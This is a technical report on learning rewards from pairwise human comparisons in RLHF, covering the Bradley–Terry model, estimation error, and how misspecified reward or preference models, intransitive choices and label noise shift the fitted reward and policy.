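# Reward misspecification and preference-model misspecification in learning from pairwise comparisons: effects on variance, mean squared error and the learned policy

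## How is a reward learned from pairwise comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system when nobody can write down its goal as a formula. People compare samples of the system's output, a statistical procedure turns their choices into a numerical score called the reward, and further training makes high-scoring output more likely. RLHF grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists robotics, games, image generation and the fine-tuning of large language models among its uses. A language model usually reaches this stage after pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on good example answers. Comparisons are useful at this point because choosing between two answers is often much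 easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

We can't observe the reward directly, so we infer it from people's choices. This requires two models, one of how the reward depends on the response and one of how stated preferences depend on rewards. Either model can be wrong. We start with the case where both are right so that we can compare the other cases with it to identify any harm.

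### The data

A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a data set of n records, which are assumed to be independent in the theory. Each record starts with a prompt X. A reference policy π_ref, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning, generates two responses, Y⁽¹⁾ and Y⁽²⁾. A person reads the prompt and both responses and picks the response they prefer. The label Z is 1 if they pick the second response and 0 if they pick the first.

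Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the person preferred it. (Two different models wrote those answers. The theory takes the simpler case in which a single reference policy produces both.)

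### From rewards to stated preferences

The reward function r*(x, y) is the number that says how good response y is for prompt x, where such a number exists. The preference function p*(x, y⁽¹⁾, y⁽²⁾) is the true probability that a person prefers the second response to the first. Reward-based methods connect the two by assuming that only the difference of the rewards matters:

p*(x, y⁽¹⁾, y⁽²⁾) = link( r*(x, y⁽²⁾) − r*(x, y⁽¹⁾) ).

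The link function turns a reward difference into a probability. Kaufmann and colleagues list two minimal requirements for it. The function must increase, so that a better response wins more often, and its values at t and −t must add to 1, so that swapping the two responses swaps their chances of winning. Equal rewards therefore give a probability of one half.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) as its link. The reward difference is then the logarithm of the odds that the better response is preferred, so a difference of 2 means odds of e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1.

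The Bradley–Terry model can also be derived from a model of noisy judgement. Suppose a person perceives each response's reward with an independent random error and picks the response that looks better. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley–Terry. Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone model instead, whose link is the normal distribution function. Theoretical work also uses a linear link, (1 + t)/2 cut off at 0 and 1, under which a reward difference of 1 makes the choice certain. The logistic link is popular in large part because it gives closed formulas for the probability and its gradient.

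Comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. Rewards of 3 and 1 for two answers to a prompt produce the same choices as rewards of 103 and 101. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, in general, two reward functions give the same preference probabilities if they differ only by a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt. The ambiguity is harmless for training because f(x) adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward on that prompt, so the best policy does not change.

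The scale of the rewards must also be set by convention. Some analysts multiply the rewards by a "rationality coefficient" that measures how reliably a person picks the better option. The choice probabilities depend only on the product of the coefficient and the reward, so the two cannot be estimated separately without outside calibration. Setting the coefficient to 1 expresses the rewards in log-odds.

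### The linear reward and its loss

To estimate r* one needs a family of candidate rewards. The simplest is linear, r_θ(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ is a list of d numerical features of the prompt and response and θ holds one weight for each. In a language model, φ can be the internal representation just before the output layer; Liu and colleagues give its length as 768 for the small version of GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. Write Δ = φ(x, y⁽²⁾) − φ(x, y⁽¹⁾) for the feature difference between the two responses. The fitted preference probability is then

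p_θ = σ(θᵀΔ),

which is ordinary logistic regression of Z on Δ with no intercept. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as the prompt's length, cancels out of Δ, and the comparisons carry no information about its weight.

The usual way to choose θ is maximum likelihood. For each candidate θ, work out how probable the observed labels would have been if that θ were the truth, and keep the candidate that makes them most probable. Since the labels are independent, the probability of the whole set is a product, and taking logarithms and reversing the sign turns the problem into minimising an average. Each comparison contributes the cross-entropy loss

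ℓ(θ) = −Z log p_θ − (1 − Z) log(1 − p_θ).

The loss is 0.105 for a candidate that gave probability 0.9 to the choice a person made, and 2.303 for one that gave it probability 0.1.

The logistic function has derivative σ(1 − σ), and with that the chain rule collapses to a short expression for the gradient:

∇ℓ(θ) = −(Z − p_θ)Δ.

Each small step against the gradient of the loss therefore moves θ in proportion to the prediction error. If p_θ = 0.9, θ moves along Δ with weight 0.1 when the person chooses the second response, and in the opposite direction with weight 0.9 when they choose the first. At the minimum, the average of (Z − p_θ)Δ over the data is zero, so the errors balance out along every feature, though they need not be zero for any particular pair of responses.

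Differentiating once more gives p_θ(1 − p_θ)ΔΔᵀ, which does not involve Z and is positive semidefinite. The loss is therefore convex, so every local minimum is global, and if the feature differences in the data span all d dimensions, there is at most one minimiser. In practice, developers often train the whole network and not just the last layer. The difference between the two responses' reward gradients then replaces Δ, and the loss is no longer convex. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) establishes a convergence rate for Bradley–Terry reward models that apply deep networks to such embeddings, but every formula can be written out only in the linear case.

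### From the reward to a policy

There are two routes from comparisons to a policy. The two-stage route first fits r_θ and then looks for the policy π that maximises

expected r_θ(X, Y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the reference policy and β > 0 sets the price of moving. The penalty has a statistical purpose, since the learned reward is most trustworthy for the kind of response that people actually compared. The one-stage route, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) by Rafailov and colleagues is the standard example, rewrites the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities and minimises the same cross-entropy loss over the policy's parameters.

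How much of the reward must be correct depends on how it is used. A system that returns the highest-scoring response needs only the ranking, and Sun and Shen base an alternative training objective on this fact. Under the penalised objective, the scale of the rewards also matters. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking, but it has the same effect as halving β, so the resulting policy moves further from π_ref.

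### Measures of error

An estimate θ̂ is random, because another n comparisons would have given another value. Fix a target θ₀, the value one would like to recover. The bias is E[θ̂] − θ₀, the average miss over repeated data sets. The variance describes the scatter of θ̂ around its own average; for a vector it is a covariance matrix, Var(θ̂), and its trace adds up the variances of the components. The mean squared error (MSE) is the expected squared distance from the target, and it splits exactly:

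E‖θ̂ − θ₀‖² = trace Var(θ̂) + ‖E[θ̂] − θ₀‖².

Bias and MSE mean nothing until someone has named the target. With both models right the choice is obvious, namely the true parameter θ*.

The fourth quantity is the suboptimality gap of a learned policy. Let J(π) be the expected true reward r*(X, Y) when policy π generates the responses. The gap is J of the best policy minus J of the learned one. Because the gap is measured with the true reward, a policy can score very well on r_θ and still have a large gap.

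### When both models are right

Suppose preferences follow reward differences through the logistic link, some θ* reproduces r* up to a constant per prompt, and the feature differences span all directions. Maximum likelihood is then consistent: θ̂ approaches θ* as n grows. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, also give its large-sample distribution, in a theorem about rankings of K responses that covers pairs as the case K = 2. The error √n(θ̂ − θ*) tends to a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance I(θ*)⁻¹, where

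I(θ*) = E[ p*(1 − p*)ΔΔᵀ ]

is the Fisher information, the amount one comparison contributes on average to pinning down θ. For a large sample, then, Var(θ̂) ≈ I(θ*)⁻¹/n.

The formula follows from the noise in the gradient and the curvature of the loss. At θ*, the gradient −(Z − p*)Δ has mean zero and covariance E[(Z − p*)²ΔΔᵀ]. A yes-or-no label with probability p* has variance p*(1 − p*), so this covariance is I(θ*). The curvature, which is the expected second derivative of the loss at θ*, is also I(θ*). The estimation error is roughly the average noise divided by the curvature, which gives a covariance of I⁻¹ · I · I⁻¹/n = I⁻¹/n. This cancellation relies on p_θ* equalling p* for the pairs in the data.

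The smallest possible case has one prompt and two fixed responses, the second better by a true reward gap of 2. Take Δ = 1, so that θ is the gap itself. The preference probability is σ(2) = 0.881, the information per comparison is 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105, and the variance of the estimated gap is about 1/(0.105n), or 9.52/n. With 1,000 comparisons the standard error is √0.00952, just under 0.1. Other gaps work the same way, since 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 2 + e^t + e^(−t) at a gap of t:

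| True reward gap | Preference probability | Information per comparison | Variance of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 4.00/n |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 5.09/n |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 9.52/n |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 56.6/n |

Lopsided pairs say little about the size of the gap, because nearly every label comes out the same way.

Here the estimate has a closed form, log(k/(n − k)), where k is the number of the n people who choose the better response. Its bias is about 3.6/n, from a second-order expansion. At n = 1,000 the bias is 0.004 and the standard error is 0.1, so the squared bias is negligible and the MSE is approximately equal to the variance. But with ten comparisons, there is a 28% chance (0.881¹⁰) that all ten people choose the better response, which makes the estimate infinite. Strictly, 9.52/n is the variance of the normal approximation.

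Zhu and colleagues avoid infinite estimates by restricting θ to a bounded set, with ‖θ‖ ≤ B and features no longer than L, and their analysis is the usual starting point for finite-sample theory in the correctly specified case. With probability at least 1 − δ, they show,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ).

Here Σ is the average of ΔΔᵀ over the observed pairs, I is the identity matrix, λ > 0 is a small constant the analyst chooses, and C does not depend on the data. The constant γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)) is the information per comparison from the table at a gap of LB, so allowing larger rewards weakens the guarantee quickly. The subscript on the left means the bound weights errors by Σ + λI, so it is tight in directions that the comparisons cover well and loose in the others.

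That looseness matters when the estimate is used to choose a policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the reward model and the preference model are both correct, but the policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward has an expected suboptimality gap of at least 0.1 for every n > 1. The reward of a rarely compared response is estimated imprecisely, and picking the maximum favours responses whose rewards happen to be overestimated. Zhu and colleagues propose scoring each policy by its lowest expected reward over all parameters in a confidence set around θ̂, then choosing the policy with the highest score. In the same problem, this pessimistic policy has a gap of at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

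## What separates a wrong reward model from a wrong preference model?

The guarantees for the correctly specified case assume that both the preference model and the reward model are correct, and either can be wrong while the other is right. Ye and colleagues distinguish the two failures. The preference model is wrong if p* is not equal to the assumed link function applied to the difference between the true rewards. The reward model is wrong if no parameter value θ makes r_θ equal r*, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

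Reward misspecification is therefore an error about what makes a response good, and preference-model misspecification is an error about how people choose. They combine in four ways:

| Reward model | Preference model | What holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Some θ* reproduces r*, and labels follow σ(reward difference) | A pair with a true gap of 2 and no recording errors |
| Wrong | Right | Labels follow σ(reward difference), but no θ reproduces r* | People like medium-length answers best; the fitted reward is proportional to length |
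| Right | Wrong | Some θ reproduces r*, but labels do not follow σ(reward difference) | The fitted reward has the right features, but a tenth of the labels are the reverse of what people chose |
| Wrong | Wrong | Neither | Reward proportional to length, and a tenth of the labels reversed |

Real data are hard to place in this table. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues use openings of IMDb film reviews as prompts, a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model. The preference model is right by construction, and they judge the reward model to be wrong because the fitted preference probabilities differ clearly from the true ones. For Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, which people labelled, they call the preference model wrong and leave open whether the reward model is wrong too. For a set of Reddit summaries, they leave both questions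 open.

### A wrong link, or no reward at all

In the milder form of preference-model misspecification, a reward does drive people's choices, but through a curve other than the logistic one. Recording errors have this effect. Suppose a random fraction ε of labels are the reverse of what the person chose. If the true reward difference is t, the second response wins with probability

p* = (1 − ε)σ(t) + ε(1 − σ(t)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(t).

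For ε below one half, this curve increases with t, and its values at t and −t add to 1, so it meets both requirements for a link. But its values stay between ε and 1 − ε. However bad a response is, it still wins at least a fraction ε of its comparisons, whereas under the logistic link its probability of winning approaches zero as it gets worse.

Some developers have built this link into their models. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Christiano and co-workers assumed in 2017 that a labeller follows Bradley–Terry 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Half of the random picks reverse the intended choice, so the assumption amounts to ε = 0.05.

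In the more serious form, no reward function represents the preferences under any link. Suppose people usually prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. With an increasing link, the rewards would have to satisfy r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible.

Preferences can fail in this way without forming a cycle. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.8, b beats c with probability 0.8, and a beats c with probability 0.6. The ranking is clear, but the reward gap between a and c would be the sum of two positive gaps, so any increasing link would give a at least a 0.8 probability of beating c. Strong stochastic transitivity requires a's probability of beating c to be at least as large as each of the other two. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that a beat c at least half the time, which holds here. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) defines a narrower condition,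 linear stochastic transitivity, under which some increasing function of a score difference gives all the probabilities. A reward function exists with some link, whether or not it is the assumed one, exactly when this condition holds.

Published results differ in which of these standards they use. According to a theorem in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a reward model can capture a set of preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle, which is a cycle of majority preferences like the one above. Here, capturing preferences means getting the direction of each majority right. The example with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 meets this standard, although no reward difference reproduces its probabilities. The stricter standard matters for the estimate because maximum likelihood fits probabilities.

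### The log-odds test

For Bradley–Terry itself there is an exact condition. If people prefer a to b with probability p, let L(a, b) = log(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds of a over b. The model sets L(a, b) = r(a) − r(b), so for any three responses to the same prompt,

L(a, b) + L(b, c) = L(a, c).

Conversely, if every triple of responses passes the test and no choice is certain, a Bradley–Terry reward exists. We can take any response o as the zero point and define r(a) = L(a, o). Additivity then gives L(a, b) = L(a, o) + L(o, b) = r(a) − r(b), which is the Bradley–Terry model with reward r.

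With k responses, there are k(k − 1)/2 preference probabilities but only k − 1 free reward differences, so the preferences must satisfy (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 independent conditions. There are no conditions for two responses, one for three and 36 for ten.

Most wrong links fail the additivity test. If the true link is F, the log-odds at a reward gap of t are g(t) = log(F(t)/(1 − F(t))), and additivity requires g(s + t) = g(s) + g(t). If all gaps can occur, the only increasing functions that satisfy this are g(t) = ct with c > 0. F therefore passes only if it is a logistic curve, possibly with a different scale. The difference in scale is harmless because the scale of the rewards is a convention.

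With any other link, the log-odds are not proportional to the reward gap. Under the Thurstone link, the standard normal distribution function, they grow faster than the gap. A gap of 1 gives log-odds of 1.668, and a gap of 2 gives 3.760, which is more than twice as much. Flipped labels make the log-odds grow more slowly than the gap. If three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and 10% of the labels are flipped, each adjacent pair has a preference probability of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.731 = 0.685 and log-odds of 0.776. If log-odds were additive, the outer pair would have log-odds of 1.552, but its probability is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.881 = 0.805, which gives log-odds of only 1.416.

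### Three cases

Three small cases isolate the errors. Each has one prompt, and people compare every pair equally often.

In the first case, only the reward model is wrong. Three responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards 0, 2 and 0, and the labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly. The analyst fits r_θ = θ × length, which implies the same log-odds, θ, for preferring length 1 to length 0 and length 2 to length 1. The true log-odds are 2 and −2, so no θ fits both.

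In the second case, the link is wrong. Two responses have a true reward gap of 2, and 10% of the labels are flipped, so the better response wins with probability 0.805 instead of 0.881.

*Case 3: no reward.* Of three responses, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.8.

| Case | Sum of the two inner log-odds | Outer log-odds | Does a Bradley–Terry reward exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
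| 1 | 2 + (−2) = 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 2, with two responses | No triple to test | No triple to test | Yes, but with a gap of 1.416 |
| 2, extended to rewards 0, 1, 2 | 1.552 | 1.416 | No |
| 3 | 2.773 | −1.386 | No |

In Case 2, a Bradley–Terry reward with a gap of 1.416 reproduces the single preference probability exactly, so the error exists only relative to the true gap of 2. If the reward is only a summary of choices, there is no misspecification. The definition instead treats r* as a fact about the responses that careless labelling obscures, because it compares p* with the link applied to r*. On that view, the estimate is too small by 0.584 however many labels are collected.

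Case 3 has no r*, so it makes no sense to ask whether r_θ can reproduce it. Case 3 is therefore not one of the four combinations in the first table, which all require a true reward.

### What a richer reward can repair

In Case 1, the analyst can remove the error by adding the square of the length as a second feature, since the reward 4 × length − 2 × length² equals 0, 2 and 0 at the three lengths. This works because the true log-odds are differences of some reward, so the family only has to grow until it contains that reward. For a finite list of responses, a table with one free number per response is always enough. A larger family does, however, require estimating more parameters from the same labels.

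In Case 3, even that table cannot match all three probabilities, because only two reward differences are free and the third must be their sum. Any network whose final output is a single score for each response has the same limit, whatever its size. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies this point to methods that look more general, including rankings of several responses at a time and reward models that take a weighted sum of several attribute scores. These methods all compare scalar scores, so their preferences are still transitive.

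A wrong link is an intermediate problem. With two responses, a free reward can match the preference probabilities exactly despite the flips, but the fitted gap is 1.416 when the true gap is 2. With three responses it can't, because matching them would take two adjacent gaps of 0.776 and an outer gap of 1.416, and the adjacent gaps must sum to the outer one. Changing the link to ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(t) fixes this and adds one parameter if ε is unknown. A cycle needs a different kind of model, which takes both responses together and returns a preference probability without first scoring each one.

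Adding inputs to the reward can fix one kind of preference-model error. If people's choices depend on something the analyst left out, such as who is judging or what came earlier in the conversation, and the data include it, then adding it to the reward's inputs can restore the reward-difference form. Ye and colleagues list context-independence, the assumption that only the prompt and the two responses matter, among the doubtful premises of reward-based models, alongside transitivity and perfectly rational users.

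### Evidence from intransitive choice

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued from observed circular preferences that utility theory can't represent many people's preferences even approximately. He expected such cycles when people judge by several criteria at once.

The classic experiment is in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky built five gambles, a to e, in which the payoff fell from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to ignore such small differences and take the higher payoff, but to choose the better odds when the gambles were far apart. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a screening session. The eight who showed signs of this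 pattern returned for five weekly sessions, over which each saw every pair 20 times.

Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction, and five of the violations were significant at the 5% level. The first participant chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but chose e over a in 85%. No reward function with an increasing link function can produce this pattern. Another participant explained the rule almost exactly as Tversky had predicted, but was not sure that it could lead to intransitive choices.

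This is evidence that cycles can happen but not that they are common, because Tversky designed the gambles to produce cycles and selected participants who were likely to show them. Tversky stated that the study did not aim to establish whether preferences are transitive in general. In a single-session follow-up with 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the chances of winning were further apart and 8 when the payoffs were closer together. Tversky also noted that several earlier preference experiments, including May's, had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity.

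The cycles could also come from a person who holds a transitive ranking at every moment but changes it from one trial to the next. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) describes this as a mixture model of transitive preference. Any one ranking of five gambles agrees with at most four of the five steps in the circle from a through e and back to a, so such a person's five long-run choice rates can add up to at most 4. The first participant's rates add up to 4.10, but with 20 trials per pair the standard error of that sum is about 0.19, so this cycle is compatible with a ranking that changes but is always transitive.

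Reward learning does no better with the wavering chooser than with the intransitive one, because p* contains the same cycle in both cases. The possible repair differs, because a model with several rewards can describe someone who switches between rankings. That repair would not work in Case 3, where the three rates add up to 2.4, because a mixture of transitive rankings can reach at most 2.

### Evidence from label noise and disagreement

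Inconsistent labels alone don't refute the Bradley–Terry model. It predicts that people will contradict themselves on close pairs, and it is wrong only if the errors don't follow the pattern it predicts, for instance if they remain common when one response is far better.

The evidence for such errors in the HH data is indirect. Ye and colleagues cite two earlier methods that correct for flipped labels using a flip rate the user sets in advance. Both performed best on HH with the rate set to 10%. This suggests some noise beyond what the logistic link allows for, but the rate that produces the best trained model doesn't measure how often labellers err.

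In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent each person's ratings were. They used ratings on a 100-point scale, not pairwise choices, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, the collection with the question about the South African president, annotators were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs of near-duplicate items (20%). One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

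In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts are, ratings within a pair of prompts differed by more than 15 points in 240 of 673 observations (36%). This probably overstates the problem, because the prompts in four of the seven pairs differ in meaning, and one prompt in each of those pairs should score higher. For the three pairs whose prompts mean the same thing, the share was 29% of 281 observations.

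The direction of these errors matters more than their frequency for the choice of link. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on average. Random flips affect a pair in the same way whichever response is better, but errors biased towards leniency favour one type of response. If pairwise choices show the same bias, adjusting the flip rate will not remove it.

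Disagreement between people can cause either form of preference-model error. Suppose half the annotators assign rewards of 0, 2 and 4 to three responses, while the other half are indifferent and choose at random. Each half follows Bradley–Terry exactly, and nobody disputes the ranking. When the two halves are pooled, the log-odds are 0.802 for each adjacent pair and 1.051 for the outer pair. Bradley–Terry requires the outer log-odds to equal the sum of the adjacent ones, 1.604, so its link is wrong for the pooled preferences.

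If annotators rank the responses differently, there may be no single reward function that matches the majority's preferences. For example, three annotators might rank three responses a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a.

Pooled pairwise labels often don't show which groups of annotators produced them. If half the annotators rank a-b-c and half rank c-b-a, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences alone do not identify the distribution of annotator types, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three responses.

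### Evidence from comparisons involving language models

There is little direct evidence of cycles in human choices between language-model responses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated data set of intransitive human preferences exists. The pipeline that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses to curate preference data for reward models treats cycles as inconsistent labels and corrects or down-weights comparisons that contradict a trusted reward model. Cleaning data this way can remove evidence of cycles and make the data fit a Bradley–Terry model better than the original choices did.

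There is more evidence about choices made by language models, which matters because they increasingly supply labels in place of people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks were factual (city populations and the half-lives of isotopes), one asked which joke was funnier, and one asked which of two people a runaway car should hit. The prompts varied in wording and showed each pair in both orders.

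For each triple, Chawla and colleagues measured how far the outer probability fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires. They compared the average shortfall with that in simulated choices, where sampling noise was the only source of violations. The simulations used the best-fitting increasing link instead of assuming the logistic one. With wording and order held fixed, the observed shortfall was larger than the simulated one in every combination of model and task, at the 5% level or better. In the car dilemma, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

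The excess over the simulations ranged from 0.0002 for one model on city populations to 0.092 for another on the car dilemma, on a scale where 1 is certainty, so some of the statistically significant violations are far too small to matter. The test substitutes each item's average win rate for its reward, which Chawla and colleagues justify by an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together. The claim that no single score per item can explain the choices, whatever the increasing link, depends on that approximation.

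Their proposed explanation is that a model's answers mix several internally consistent rankings. They fitted such a mixture, adding a chance of random choice to each ranking, and often found more than one ranking. Human votes on the car dilemma gave an effective number of 2.57 rankings, where 1 would mean a single shared ranking, so the human annotators also differed. But the explanation is incomplete, because for one model, Gemma 4 31B, the fit found a single ranking in three of the four tasks, and its choices in those tasks still violated strong stochastic transitivity.

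### Differences in terminology

The literature doesn't use these names consistently. In the abstract of the April 2025 version of their paper, Ye and colleagues say that Bradley–Terry relies on doubtful assumptions about human preferences, and they call the resulting problem "reward model misspecifications". In this report's terms that is preference-model misspecification, and Ye and colleagues distinguish the two in the body of the paper. Kaufmann and colleagues write of a misspecified human feedback model, a broader term that also covers mistaken beliefs about which options the person was choosing from, or whether they were trying to teach the system or just answering the question.

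*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adds a third kind of error, a wrong reference policy. Some methods need the probabilities that π_ref gave to the responses, and the analyst may have to estimate them if another model or a mix of models wrote the responses. This error concerns how the responses were generated, so it can occur even when the reward model and the preference model are both right.

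Papers differ even on what the narrower term means. Xu and colleagues class methods based on direct preference optimization as robust to a wrong reward model, because these methods do not fit a separate one. Ye and colleagues blame a wrong reward model for the performance of direct preference optimization in the film-review experiment. They reason that a policy with limited flexibility can express only some rewards, which may not include the true one. The definition at the start of this section matches Ye and colleagues' usage, because it counts a reward model as wrong when no parameter value reproduces r*, even if the parameters do not belong to a separate reward model.

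## What does the estimate converge to when a model is wrong?

When the reward model and the preference model are both right, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true parameter θ* as the number of comparisons grows. When one of them is wrong, the estimate usually still converges to a single value, but that value depends on more than people's preferences. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) gives a unified account of this limit and credits Berk and Huber with first asking, independently, whether it exists.

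### The best-fitting parameter

As n grows, the average loss at each θ approaches its expected value. The estimate θ̂ therefore approaches the parameter that minimises the expected loss,

θ̄ = argmin E[ℓ(θ)].

The estimate converges to the best-fitting parameter, which statisticians also call the pseudo-true parameter. For a linear reward, this parameter exists and is unique if the feature differences span all d dimensions and no preference is certain.

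To see in what sense it fits best, take one pair of responses and average the cross-entropy loss over the label:

−p* log p_θ − (1 − p*) log(1 − p_θ) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p_θ).

The first term on the right is the loss of a model that gives the true probability, and it doesn't depend on θ. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no variables, p* log(p*/p_θ) + (1 − p*) log((1 − p*)/(1 − p_θ)), which is zero when p_θ = p* and positive otherwise. So θ̄ minimizes the average divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it.

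The gradient of the loss leads to a more useful description. For one comparison it is −(Z − p_θ)Δ, and for a given pair the label Z averages to p*. Write p̄ = σ(θ̄ᵀΔ) for the fitted probability. At the minimum the expected gradient is zero, which gives

E[(p* − p̄)Δ] = 0.

The difference p* − p̄ is the fit error for a pair. If the model is right, every fit error is zero and the condition holds. If the model is wrong, the condition gives only one equation per feature, so the weighted errors cancel across pairs but are not all zero. For example, if length is the only feature and the model understates the longer response's chances on some pairs, it must overstate them on others so that the errors, weighted by the difference in length, sum to zero.

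### The limit in the three cases

In Case 1, the responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2 and rewards 0, 2 and 0, and the fitted reward is θ × length. The middle response beats either of the others with probability 0.881, and the outer two split evenly. With all pairs equally common, the condition reads

(0.881 − σ(θ̄)) + (0.119 − σ(θ̄)) + 2(0.5 − σ(2θ̄)) = 0,

where the factor 2 is the length difference between the outer responses. The solution is θ̄ = 0. The fitted model gives every pair a probability of one half, with fit errors of 0.381 and −0.381 on the two adjacent pairs. Someone who read θ̄ as the effect of length would conclude that length is irrelevant, although people choose the medium-length response 88% of the time. There is no true θ to measure the bias against, but the reward gaps will do: the fitted gaps are 0 and 0, and the true ones are 2 and −2.

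In Case 2, where 10% of the labels are flipped, the condition for the single pair forces σ(θ̄) to equal p*, so θ̄ is 1.416. The fit error is zero and the bias is −0.584.

When three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 2, the same flips leave small errors in the fit. If each response has its own free score and all pairs are equally common, adjacent fitted scores are 0.736 apart. The model understates the better response's chance of being preferred by 0.009 on each adjacent pair and overstates it by 0.009 on the pair with rewards 0 and 2.

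In Case 3, each response wins 80% of its comparisons with one rival and 20% with the other. Equal scores satisfy the condition, but they imply a 50% win rate in every pair, so the fit error is 0.3 in favour of the usual winner.

| Case | Best-fitting value | True value | Largest fit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: wrong reward | Gaps of 0 and 0 | Gaps of 2 and −2 | 0.381 |
| 2: wrong link, two responses | Gap of 1.416 | Gap of 2 | 0 |
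| 3: no reward | Equal scores | None exists | 0.3 |

The size of the fit errors is a poor guide to the bias, since Case 2 combines a perfect fit with a wrong gap.

### The limit depends on which pairs people compare

The expectation in the condition runs over the pairs in the data, and the reference policy π_ref generates those pairs. A different π_ref gives the fit errors different weights, so θ̄ can change even though nobody's preferences have. In Case 1 the effect is large:

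| Share of lengths 0, 1 and 2 under π_ref | θ̄ |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.22 |
| one third each | 0 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | −0.22 |
| 0, 0.50, 0.50 | −2.00 |

Pairs of equal length have Δ = 0 and don't affect the fit. Among the remaining pairs in the third row, 0–1, 1–2 and 0–2 occur in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1. The fitted weight on length is positive if the policy writes mostly short and medium responses, because the longer one usually wins, and negative if it writes mostly medium and long ones.

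None of this happens when the model is right. Once the analyst adds squared length as a feature, every fit error is zero, so the errors balance under any weighting and all four middle rows give the same two weights. In the first and last rows, the data contain only one informative pair, which can't determine two weights. The problem there is a lack of coverage, rather than a limit that changes with the weighting.

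Training changes the distribution of pairs. Under the penalised objective, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. Starting from the third row with β = 1, this gives the three lengths probabilities of 0.33, 0.41 and 0.26. If people then compare responses from the new policy, the best-fitting weight on length drops from 0.22 to 0.08.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that direct preference optimization (DPO) performs the same weighted projection, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, labels that follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and a one-parameter policy. Near its starting point, this policy can express only rewards of the form (α, −α, 0). If people compare the first and third responses far more often than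 the other pairs, the fit makes α positive, and the second response, which is the best, gets the lowest score. Applying the balance condition to their example gives α = −0.43 when all pairs are compared equally often, which ranks the best response first. The fitted α becomes positive once the first and third responses are compared about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs.

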